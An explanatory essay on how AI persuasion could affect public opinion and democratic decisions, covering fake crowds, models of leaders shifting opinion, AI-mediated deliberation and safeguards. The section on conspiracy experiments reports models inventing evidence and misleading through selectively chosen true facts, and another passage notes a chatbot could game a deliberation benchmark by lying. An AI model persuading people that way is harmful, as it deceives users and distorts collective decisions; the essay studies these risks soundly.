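So far, most known operations have reached few people. Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's human-run Twitter campaign around the 2016 American election, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. According to Michigan Public (2024), few real people responded to the first AI-assisted operations that OpenAI reported, and some of those who did called the posts fake.

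More recent operations seem to have had the same problem. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a network, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts for a campaign against new American data centres. According to Breezy Scroll, OpenAI said the operations it disrupted between late 2025 and early 2026 gained limited traction. Two Six Technologies studied fake Russian and Chinese accounts over three years and found that the typical account got one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year it also found about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers. These averaged 17 to 22 responses per post, many from real people.

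This is good evidence that AI doesn't automatically give a fake account an audience, but weaker evidence that fake crowds don't work, partly because it covers only the operations that somebody caught. Likes and shares are also a poor measure of perceived support. A fake comment under a senator's post can reach the senator's readers even if the account behind it has no followers, and someone who scrolls past 40 such comments without responding to any may still conclude that most people are angry. Measuring this effect would require asking people what they think others believe, and none of these figures come from such a survey.

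### When people stop trusting crowds

People may stop trusting online crowds once they expect fakes, and fake crowds would then have little effect. Suppose everyone in Granovetter's example assumes half the participants they see are fake. In the crowd with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on, people would count the real participant and the fake one as one person, so nobody else would join and the manipulation would fail.

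But people would discount a genuine crowd in the same way. The crowd with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on contains no fakes, but its first participant now counts as only half a person. The person with threshold 1 therefore stays at home, and only one person protests instead of 100.

Discounting also loses information. Suppose the voters choosing a judge learn that half of the accounts are fakes that always endorse Smith. The chance that the next account endorses Smith is then 5/6 if Smith is better and 4/6 if Jones is better, so an endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.25 instead of 2. Three endorsements of Smith now count for slightly less than one did before (1.25³ ≈ 1.95), even if all three come from real people. Endorsements of Jones keep their full weight. Jones's campaign could therefore benefit from posting easily spotted fakes that endorse Smith. Schroeder and colleagues similarly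 suggest that some manipulators may welcome exposure, because it spreads confusion.

He and colleagues cite research in which people could tell AI-written text from human writing only 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. People may therefore be unable to discount only the fakes, and real users may have to defend themselves against accusations of being bots. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to retreat into private groups, and others to rely on follower counts and verification badges, which favour celebrities and politicians over ordinary citizens. They also see a possible benefit if more people turn to professional journalism.

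Widespread distrust of opinions posted online could slow changes in visible opinion, which would help rulers whose opponents still hide their views. If Tunisians had assumed before the Arab Spring that half of their government's critics on Facebook were fake, they would have had less reason to risk a demonstration. A crowd in the street is much harder to fake, but the first protesters have to go out before there is a crowd to see.

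## What would political leaders do if opinion became cheap to move?

Governments could also use AI persuasion to win support for their own policies. In Kunievsky's 2025 model, *Polarization by Design*, leaders are limited by how hard it is to change public opinion. The paper concludes that if AI made persuasion easier, a leader without a rival would tend to push the public towards an even split, while two rivals might instead try to lock in a large majority.

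The model has two policies, such as building nuclear power stations or not building them. A leader can adopt a policy if more than half the public supports it, and at exactly 50% she can adopt either. Her preference depends on circumstances, such as the price of gas, and may change from one period to the next. In each period she sees the circumstances, pays to shift opinion if she wants to, and then adopts a policy. Each extra point of support costs more than the one before.

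Suppose that getting the policy she wants is worth 1 to her, and that shifting a share d of the public costs

cost = k × d²

where a lower k means cheaper persuasion. In the last period she has no future to plan for. She will raise support to 50% if this costs no more than 1, and she won't pay for a bigger majority because it is no use to her.

| Support for her policy | Shift needed (points) | Cost if k = 25 | Cost if k = 4 |
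|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 15 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 25 | 1.56 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 50 | 6.25 | 1.00 |

With k at 25, the leader will shift opinion by at most 20 points, since 25 × 0.2² = 1. If support starts at 35%, she raises it to 50%, but if it starts at 25%, she doesn't try to change it and the public gets its way. If AI cuts k to 4, she will raise support to 50% from any lower starting point, so public opinion no longer stops her from doing anything.

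### Why a leader might divide the public

A leader who expects to stay in power also has to consider that she might change her mind. Suppose k is 25, and she and 60% of the public support the power stations. There is a 50% chance that she will oppose them next period, when only 40% of the public will agree with her. Raising that to 50% would then cost 0.25, so her expected cost is 0.125.

She can reduce this cost by making her own policy less popular now. If she lowers support from 60% to about 56.7%, the cost is 0.028 immediately and an average of 0.056 next period, or 0.083 in total. This is the lowest total she can achieve if she cares about both periods equally. At 50% support, she could switch policies without persuading anybody, but getting there in one step would cost 0.25.

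Kunievsky proves that this logic holds for a single leader who governs indefinitely, and for any persuasion cost of this general shape. No level of support is worth more to her than 50%. She never moves opinion further from 50%, so she leaves it alone once it gets there. But the proof doesn't show that opinion always reaches 50%. In the two-period example, if 80% of the public supported the power stations and k were 25, she would do nothing, because reversing such a large majority would cost more than it was worth. If k were 4, she would lower support to 70%.

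Kunievsky also proves that when persuasion gets cheaper, a leader moves opinion at least as far towards 50% in a single step as before. However, the proof holds the value of next period's opinion fixed, as if persuasion were cheap for only one period. If it stays cheap, keeping opinion near 50% as insurance against a change of mind is also worth less. The leader who starts with opinion at 60% moves it to 56.7% whether k is 25 or 4.

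The broader claim that cheaper persuasion speeds up polarization therefore depends more on Kunievsky's numerical results, which use the same kind of cost formula and specific values for everything else. As k falls, the leader intervenes over a much wider range of starting opinions and reaches an even split sooner. She also pushes harder towards 50% if she is patient or has more at stake. She has less reason to if the public already supports the policy she will probably want in future.

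### Why two rivals might lock opinion in

In the two-leader version, the rivals take turns in office and always want opposite policies. Only the one in office can shift opinion. Kunievsky solves a two-period game exactly and finds that the first leader has four options worth considering. She can leave opinion alone, move it to 50%, or move it to either of the two points where her rival would no longer find it worthwhile to reverse the majority.

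Suppose again that k is 25, that 60% support the power stations and that the first leader wants to build them. If she leaves support at 60%, her rival can reverse the majority for 0.25. If she spends 0.25 to raise support to 70%, reversing it would cost him 1, which is all he would gain, and Kunievsky assumes that he then leaves it alone. The power stations stay, and there is a 50% chance that she will still want them, so she gains 0.5 on average for the 0.25 she spent. Starting from 40%, she would raise support only to 50%, because reaching 70% would cost 2.25.

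This plan fails when persuasion is cheap. If k is 4, the rival can afford to move opinion by 50 points, so only unanimous support would stop him. Raising support from 60% to 100% would cost the first leader 0.64, more than the 0.5 she could expect to gain.

Kunievsky has only numerical results for a long rivalry, and the game may have other equilibria besides those computed. When persuasion is expensive, neither leader acts across large ranges of opinion, so a big majority can last. When it is cheap, opinion converges on an even split, because neither leader can stop the other from reversing a majority. At costs in between, rivalry can make the public either more or less divided.

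Kunievsky assumes both rivals face the same persuasion costs, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case. If the first leader's cost parameter k fell to 4 while her rival's stayed at 25, she could lock in support at 70% at a cost of only 0.04. He could never lock in his own support, because she would find it worthwhile to reverse any majority he built. AI therefore makes lock-in much easier for a leader whose rival lacks it, although it makes lock-in harder when both sides have it.

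### How realistic is the model?

"Polarization" in this model means only that the public is evenly split. Two countries could each be split 50–50 on nuclear power, one because most people hardly care and the other because half the public hates the other half's position. The political scientist Fiorina, writing for the Hoover Institution in the mid-2000s, described Americans as "closely divided but not deeply divided". On abortion, only about 30% of Democrats wanted it legal in all circumstances, and only about 30% of Republicans wanted it illegal in all circumstances. In *What About Affective Polarization?*, Fiorina (2024) quotes researchers who argue that dislike between parties' supporters is largely distinct from disagreement about issues.

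Unlike the leader in the model, a real leader can't hold opinion at exactly 50%, so she would need to win over at least a few people each time she changed course. That is easiest when many people are nearly indifferent. A leader who wanted to be able to change course later might therefore prefer a public that is closely divided but doesn't feel strongly, and would have good reason to avoid stirring up the hatred that people usually associate with polarization.

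Opinion in the model also stays where the leader puts it, whereas most people in the American panels drifted back to their settled views. In the experiments on AI persuasion, only 14% of the effect remained after ten months. If the same share of a shift survived until the leader's next decision, she would gain little by lowering support in advance, and would move it from 60% to 59.3% instead of 56.7%. She would also fail to lock in a gain, because support that she had raised from 60% to 70% would fall back to 61.4%, and her rival could reverse it for about 0.32. She would have to keep persuading people to hold opinion in place. Unless shifts last, a leader has little reason either to divide the public or to lock it in.

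Voters in the model never become suspicious, even if the leader argues for nuclear power one year and against it the next. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), which models propaganda by a regime and its opponents, makes a similar assumption and calls it pivotal to its results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), Egorov and Sonin instead assume that some people expect an AI adviser to tell them what they would like to believe. Those people filter out the predictable slant but still learn less than they would from an honest adviser. People who underestimate the slant mistake it for information and become more polarized.

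Even modest suspicion could restrain a leader. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about bias weakened ChatGPT's arguments by 28%. If a warning weakened her campaign as much, the most she could move opinion would fall from 20 points to 14.4, too little to raise support from 35% to 50%.

Kunievsky also assumes that any shift is possible at some price. In *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025), where a challenger persuades voters with verifiable information, some elections are unwinnable with public advertising but winnable with targeted advertising. Private conversations with AI could make targeting easier, but real prices have not fallen nearly as far as in the example. Cutting k from 25 to 4 makes persuasion 84% cheaper, whereas Chen and colleagues' estimates put AI only about a quarter to a half below the cost of traditional methods, which still scale better, according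 to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

Finally, a change of circumstances in the model affects what the leader wants but not what the public wants. In Finland, Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed what both leaders and the public wanted, and no leader had needed to divide the public over NATO beforehand. Dividing the public as insurance is more useful against changes that voters can't see or don't care about, such as a private deal with a coalition partner.

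### If persuasion were free

A single leader benefits from an evenly split public only because changing opinion later would take resources. If persuasion were effortless, she could create a majority for either policy whenever she wanted and would have no reason to prefer 50% support to 90%.

Her motive may disappear well before that. Suppose every campaign also has a fixed cost of 0.01, for staff and planning. With k at 25, the leader who starts at 60% saves 0.042 by lowering support in advance, so she campaigns. With k at 4, she would save only 0.007, less than the fixed cost, so she doesn't. But a leader who starts at 80% does nothing when k is 25, campaigns when k is 4, and does nothing again when k is 0.5. Cheaper persuasion can therefore give leaders a reason to divide the public at first, then remove it as the cost falls further.

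Effortless persuasion would still be bad for democracy. Each new government could create majority support for whatever it wanted, so public opinion would follow policy instead of restraining it. In Kunievsky's model, rivals take turns in office whatever the public thinks, but real leaders who could move opinion effortlessly would probably use that ability to win elections, which may be a stronger motive than insurance.

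### What would count as evidence?

Kunievsky doesn't test the model on data, and an evenly divided country would be weak evidence for it, because other mechanisms also produce even splits. Korbel, Dahdoul and Thurner (2025), in *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model*, studied 6,357 races for the US House of Representatives between 1980 and 2020. In their model, friends pull voters towards one another while each voter also follows one of two campaigns. Once both campaigns spend more than about $1.83 million, voters mostly follow their own campaign, and results in closely matched districts cluster near 50–50 without anyone needing to want an even split. In real elections, causation may also run the other way, since parties spend most where they expect a close race.

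*Divide and Diverge* (Bonomi, 2024) describes a different reason for rival parties to divide voters. Each party gives power to its most valuable members first, so each additional share of power is worth less to it. Suppose the value to a party is the square root of its share of power. A steady half is then worth 0.71, while alternating between 10% and 90% is worth 0.63 on average. Both parties therefore gain when voters' positions move further apart, because each keeps a loyal base in bad years. In Kunievsky's model, by contrast, rivalry can give leaders a reason to build large majorities. Bonomi's parties don't spend resources to reverse each other's majorities, so both models could be right about different situations.

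Other recent models of competing persuaders are less informative about either motive. In *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* (2026), two persuaders influence the same network, and in one experiment they disagree about a single member. Doubling their disagreement doubles how far opinions move and quadruples the loss from competition. But the persuaders plan only one step ahead, so they have no reason to lock opinion in for later. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) gives two campaigns equal budgets to influence a population of AI agents. It warns that an apparent victory may reflect the language model's own leanings rather than a campaign's strategy.

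A more distinctive sign of Kunievsky's one-leader model would be a secure government that paid to weaken support for its own popular policy, since a government that simply wanted to be popular would try to strengthen that support. This spending should occur mostly on issues where the government might soon change course, and it should stop once support was close to 50%. Researchers would need records of what the government spent and which side it argued for, because polls alone couldn't show who had moved opinion.

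Lock-in should look different, and economists have studied something similar in government debt. *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) shows how a government that expects a higher-spending successor may borrow more to limit what that successor can do. In the model in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987), debt is larger when the parties disagree more and when the government is less likely to win re-election.

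If leaders treat opinion in the same way, a government that expects to lose would probably campaign hardest for policies that already have a majority and that its rival would reverse, whereas an ordinary election campaign would concentrate on winning undecided voters. Campaigns for these majority-backed policies should become rarer once both parties have cheap AI persuasion, and more common if only the governing party has it.

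## Can AI-assisted deliberation change minds quickly without the harm?

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people weigh reasons and information before giving a judgment. It depends on people hearing the other side's best argument, which a leader who wants a majority has little reason to present. Deliberation can also change minds within days, so it is a good test of whether fast change has to be harmful.

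The main evidence comes from deliberative polls. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a few days of discussion and then repeat the survey. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such poll, America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 voters answered the same survey questions but did not take part in the event.

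Over the weekend, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while the control group hardly changed its views on anything. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average Republican moved about 23 points on refugees, compared with about 14 points in the best experiments on AI persuasion. Democrats changed too, by up to 40 percentage points on the most ambitious proposals for redistribution. Democrats and Republicans moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that most divided them.

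These changes were probably more than a response to pressure. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing materials, and the moderators did not share their own opinions. Participants answered the final questionnaires confidentially and never had to reach a group decision. They also moved left on immigration but right on the economy, which a simple partisan slant would not explain. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that opinions tended to move towards the side that speakers supported, and moved further when the speakers justified their arguments well. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if people were responding to reasons.

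### Did the changes last?

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the participants again ten months later. The table gives their average scores on the 26 most divisive proposals, where 0 is the most liberal position and 10 the most conservative.

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later | Share of the change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
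| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |

The three largest changes had mostly disappeared, and what remained seems to disappear too when compared with the control group, whose views had also shifted slightly by then. Persistence in the AI persuasion experiments was 14% over the same length of time, so we can't tell from persistence alone whether people changed their minds through careful discussion or one-sided argument.

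Fishkin and colleagues argue that this fading doesn't matter much for public consultation. The weekend shows what people think when the arguments are fresh, and a government can use that as advice even after the participants return to their usual friends and news. But a government shouldn't treat the result as a forecast of what the public will support when a law takes effect a year later.

The weekend may have had a longer-lasting effect on voting. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, while the control group favoured him by 4. Fishkin and colleagues think deliberation made people more interested in politics, since participants later followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to feel that their opinions were worth hearing. However, the participants were slightly more liberal than the control group from the start. In a model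 that allows for such differences, the change in policy views over the weekend accounts for only about a 2-point increase in the chance of voting for Biden, so the 28-point lead is weak evidence that a weekend of discussion can transform an election.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Deliberative polls are expensive, and a moderator can help only one small group at a time. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether AI could do part of the work. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could discuss things under ideal conditions. It usually worked with groups of five:

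1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predictions, and the members then rank the leading candidates themselves.
5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The system writes revised versions, and the members vote again.

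Suppose five people discuss a bus lane, and the options are to build it, to try it for six months, or to drop the idea. Two members rank building first, the trial second and dropping it last. Two others have the opposite order. The fifth likes the trial best and building second best. The trial beats each of the other options 3 to 2 head to head, so it wins even though only one person ranks it first.

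The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They gave the mediators some training and offered them a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. These mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than an experienced mediator. The AI's speed is more impressive, since it wrote its statements in seconds while people needed several minutes.

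Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share from the majority's, so a group split 3 to 2 scores 20 and a group split 4 to 1 scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. This modest change didn't happen in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Groups converged by a similar amount when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that mediation matters more than AI.

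The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the British population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit stayed the same. The surveys came immediately before and after the discussions, so they can't show whether the increase lasted.

### Later experiments with AI facilitators

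Newer systems can join a live discussion, and the results have been mixed. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money among charities after five minutes of discussion. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because the groups' median agreement was already 91 out of 100 after the first discussion.

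Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but messages were no more evenly spread among group members than in groups without one. The facilitators also affected where the money went. Groups with one of them gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator did. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. They think the AI facilitator gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them in its summaries.

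Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got better results on a task with a correct answer. Groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts the others didn't, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so they had to share what they knew. The AI didn't know the right answer. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and questioned early agreement. With its help, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% without it.

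A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from members agreeing more often rather than being better informed. The size of the gain is also uncertain because there were only 46 groups in each condition. Still, it makes sense that an AI facilitator would help most when people have different parts of the information needed to find the answer, and less when they already agree.

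AI can also improve the tone of a discussion. In an experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, an AI suggested less hostile wording to Americans who disagreed about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and rated the conversations better when they did. But good ratings aren't enough to show that AI is better than a human facilitator. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups rated both AI and human facilitators positively, and were about equally willing to work together again with or without a facilitator.

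### If AI moves people the way deliberation does

Most people who discuss politics with AI do so alone. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether such conversations change opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. None of the models had instructions to persuade. About a quarter of the participants discussed travel, as a control, and the rest discussed policy proposals, 65 in all, from four earlier deliberative polls.

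The average changes were positively associated with those in the deliberative polls, both for political proposals (p = 0.02) and for proposals about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). If there were no association, researchers would see one at least this strong only about 2% and 1% of the time, respectively. These p-values don't measure how closely the two sets of changes matched. The travel conversations showed no such association, so it seems to come from discussing the proposals.

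The deliberative polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the AI may have told people what they wanted to hear. Participants from the other party in a deliberative poll are less likely to do that.

An AI could be slanted even if its effects correlated perfectly with the poll's. Suppose deliberation raises support for one proposal by 1 point, leaves a second unchanged and lowers support for a third by 1 point. An AI that raised support for the three by 3, 2 and 1 points would have a correlation of 1 with the poll, even though it raised support for the third proposal and deliberation lowered it. Researchers would need to compare the sizes of the changes as well as their pattern.

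A more basic problem is that the benchmark compares people's final views, while deliberative polls get their legitimacy from how people reach them. A chatbot could score well by lying to people until they adopted the Dallas participants' views. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that models might move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons. They recommend additional tests of accuracy and balance, and they don't want developers to train models to score well on the benchmark.

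They also assume that the opinion changes in deliberative polls come mainly from good influences, such as new information and reflection, and that another random sample would have changed in much the same way. If both assumptions hold, a large mismatch is a good reason to investigate an AI model, but it doesn't prove manipulation, since the AI may have had better information than the briefing materials. A match is weaker evidence that the AI's influence is legitimate, because many different conversations could produce a match.

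### Who chooses the options?

Whoever runs an AI mediator can influence the outcome by leaving out an option, even if nobody's preferences change and the votes are counted honestly. In the bus lane example, suppose the system never suggests a six-month trial. Building the lane then beats dropping it by 3 to 2, because the fifth member prefers building, and the group endorses a permanent lane instead of a trial. The operator might not intend this, since AI systems can introduce a slant even when they only edit people's posts.

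The voting rule is also a political choice. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Palomo Hernández that a mediator's goals, training data and method of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. For example, an earlier version of the Habermas Machine could give everyone equal weight or consider only the person who disagreed most.

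Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, reply that an explicit voting rule makes such choices visible, so people can debate and change them. In the 2024 experiments, participants could also object to a statement, and the revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group. The researchers found no clear sign that slanted statements had caused the opinion changes in the citizens' assembly, although the test was too imprecise to rule that out. These are good replies to the charge that the system ignores minorities, but they don't fully answer the worry about missing options, because people may not notice that a proposal is missing if none of them had thought of it.

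### Is the agreement real?

A vague statement can win broad support because each person reads it differently. In the main experiments with the Habermas Machine, participants said in 67% of cases that the final group statement expressed their view better than their own original opinion did, and in 60% of cases they said their view hadn't changed. So in at least 27% of cases, participants said both. In those cases, the AI may have found better words for what people already thought, or words vague enough to suit everyone.

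The political theorist Volpe, whom *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also discusses, objects to making consensus the goal of deliberation, and argues that Habermas didn't think it should be the goal either. People can understand each other better and still disagree. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of a single view. Such statements would make the Habermas Machine more useful for finding where a group disagrees, but its training still rewards statements that members endorse.

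AI-assisted deliberation may also leave out the personal relationships that form when people meet face to face. The Habermas Machine's developers accept that this can happen with their system, because its users wrote to it in private. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

### From a small group to a whole country

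People who accept an invitation to deliberate agree to spend time on politics, which most voters rarely do. AI can reduce the cost of mediation, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An hour with the Habermas Machine covers three questions, so 10 million voters would spend 10 million hours deliberating on three questions, however quickly the AI wrote.

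*Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. They would save time, but voters wouldn't hear the arguments themselves, so there would be little reason to expect their opinions to change. A small random group can still advise everyone else, as Fishkin and colleagues intend. The public would then have to decide whether to trust advice from people who had learned things most voters hadn't.

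Private conversations with AI also don't create common knowledge. In the office of 100, balanced chatbots could raise the number who want to move from 60 to 80 without any of the 80 learning that they were in the majority. The Habermas Machine partly avoids this problem, because every member of a group sees the same winning statement. To create common knowledge across a whole country, the organisers would have to publish the result and the reasons for it, and people would have to believe the organisers.

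Córdova and colleagues' experiment suggests that sharing an AI matters even in a small group. Only an AI that wrote to everyone led members to reveal significantly more of the facts pointing to the right candidate than groups without AI did. An AI that wrote to each member privately improved decisions as much as the shared one, but in both cases the members also talked to one another.

### When is a fast change safe?

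If the 10% of voters who switched to Yes in the independence example had done so after a week of excellent deliberation, they would have had better reasons, but the country would be no more prepared for independence. If the switch then faded as much as the changes on immigration did in America in One Room, 2.8 of the 10 points would remain after ten months, and support for independence would fall from 55% to about 48%.

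The vote might still have been right, because people may have judged better just after deliberating than ten months later, when they had forgotten many of the arguments. But the government would have to carry out an irreversible decision that most voters no longer supported.

Deliberation can make a fast change of opinion better reasoned, but it doesn't make it safer to act on that change immediately. Hearing strong arguments from both sides seems essential, and discussion probably matters too, since Fishkin and colleagues report little or no opinion change in earlier deliberative polls among people who only received information. Confidential answers protect people from pressure to agree, and a public result lets others learn what has changed and why. None of these features requires opinion to change slowly, so any delay can come afterwards, between the new judgment and a decision that is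 hard to reverse.

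## What could protect collective decisions if opinion became fast?

Slow opinion change gives a country time before it acts, but the rules for making decisions can provide that time instead. Under section 73 of Finland's constitution, parliament can approve a constitutional amendment by a simple majority, but the proposal then waits until after the next election, when the new parliament has to pass it by two thirds of the votes cast. In urgent cases, parliament can skip the wait with five sixths of the votes.

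Suppose 46% of Finns support an amendment, and a campaign adds 10 percentage points just before the first vote. If half of the remaining gain disappears every four months, as in the insulation law example, support will be back to about 47% when Finns elect a new parliament a year later. The campaigners could restore it to 56% by winning another 8.75 points just before the election, so the delay would nearly double their costs. At Chen and colleagues' prices, the two AI campaigns would cost between $90 and $141 for each voter gained, which cancels most or all of AI's saving over traditional methods.

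A delay between two votes protects much less against persuasion that never stops. If people consult a slanted assistant every day, it will still be influencing them at the second vote, without anyone having to run a second campaign.

Waiting for a second vote resembles inertia, since a proposal that keeps its majority still passes, only later. A supermajority is more like stubbornness, because it gives the existing arrangement a lasting advantage. It also means that defenders of that arrangement need to persuade fewer people. If a referendum requires two thirds and 70% of voters support a reform, opponents can stop it by persuading 4% of voters to switch sides. Under simple majority rule, they would need to persuade about 20%.

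Staggered terms and minimum gaps between votes also make a short burst of persuasion less useful. The United States elects only about a third of its Senate every two years, so a campaign that swept one election couldn't replace most senators. By the next election, less than 0.2 points of a 10-point gain would remain. British law requires at least seven years between referendums on Irish unity in Northern Ireland, so campaigners can't repeat the vote until it falls in a favourable week. But voters who regretted rejecting unity would also have to wait seven years to vote again.

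Some countries ban campaigning just before a vote. Hill and colleagues found that the effect of presidential advertising has a half-life of four days, so two days of silence would cut a 10-point effect to about 7 points. With the 3.6-month half-life estimated from AI conversations, 9.9 points would remain, though AI's effect probably fades faster than that at first. Silence can also delay corrections. During Slovakia's 48-hour silence before the 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a party leader seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. Nor does a ban on campaigning stop people from asking a chatbot the evening before the vote whom they should choose.

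Legislatures would have to set up most of these delays in advance, because a party that has just won a majority has little reason to slow itself down. In the independence example, where the choice is hard to reverse, a second vote a year later on the negotiated terms would show whether the 10% who had switched to Yes still wanted independence. The delay would also give the civil service time to prepare a currency. But the rest of the country could offer terrible terms in the hope that voters would change their minds.

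### Can an accuracy rule favour the truth?

Delay helps people correct a mistake only if they can find out the truth in the meantime. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI system instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Fact-checks found that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

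| AI system | Change in belief after arguing for the theory (points) | Change after arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

With either of the first two systems, the truth had no clear advantage on average. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. The truth did seem to produce more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

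Telling the model to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds but left it about as good at arguing against them. In 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed the facts. When it did comply, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, although only about 6% of its claims were clearly false. It could mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which a rule that checked each claim separately would miss.

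A dishonest operator can also easily leave out an instruction to be accurate, so the safeguard has to be part of the model. The fourth experiment suggests this is possible. The researchers gave four leading models of the time permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points even when it was instructed to raise it.

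Correction also worked well. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy then had a second conversation, in which an AI system rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from a system that had access to the false claims each person had heard. Someone misled in a private conversation might never receive a correction, or might receive it after voting.

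False beliefs may also spread less easily than true ones. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after people heard the case against it, but rose by less than 9 points with any of the models after they heard the case for it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. But nobody posted anything, and everyone in the experiments was unsure to begin with, so we can't tell how committed believers would react.

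### Slower messages and labels

An AI company or a regulator could also limit how much an AI system writes and how fast it replies. But AI slowed to a human pace still matched the coached debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and one company could run a million such conversations at once. A general limit would make assistants worse at explaining a medical diagnosis or a tax form. A limit on political conversations alone would require someone to decide which conversations are political, and some, such as those about heating bills, are hard to classify.

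Labeling messages as AI-generated is easier, but it doesn't seem to make a good argument much less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the labels.

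Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. In another experiment, the AI label made little difference when the message suited the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because of how researchers measure persuasion, since people can rate an argument as weak and still change their minds because of it.

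A label that reveals a slant, like DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about ChatGPT, may work better than one that reveals only that the author is an AI. The law could therefore require a campaign chatbot to name the campaign that runs it. Labels that identify AI accounts might also help against fake crowds. An argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, but 80 critics of a bus lane count for much less if readers know that 40 of them are software. But people who run fake accounts won't label them, so platforms would have to detect them.

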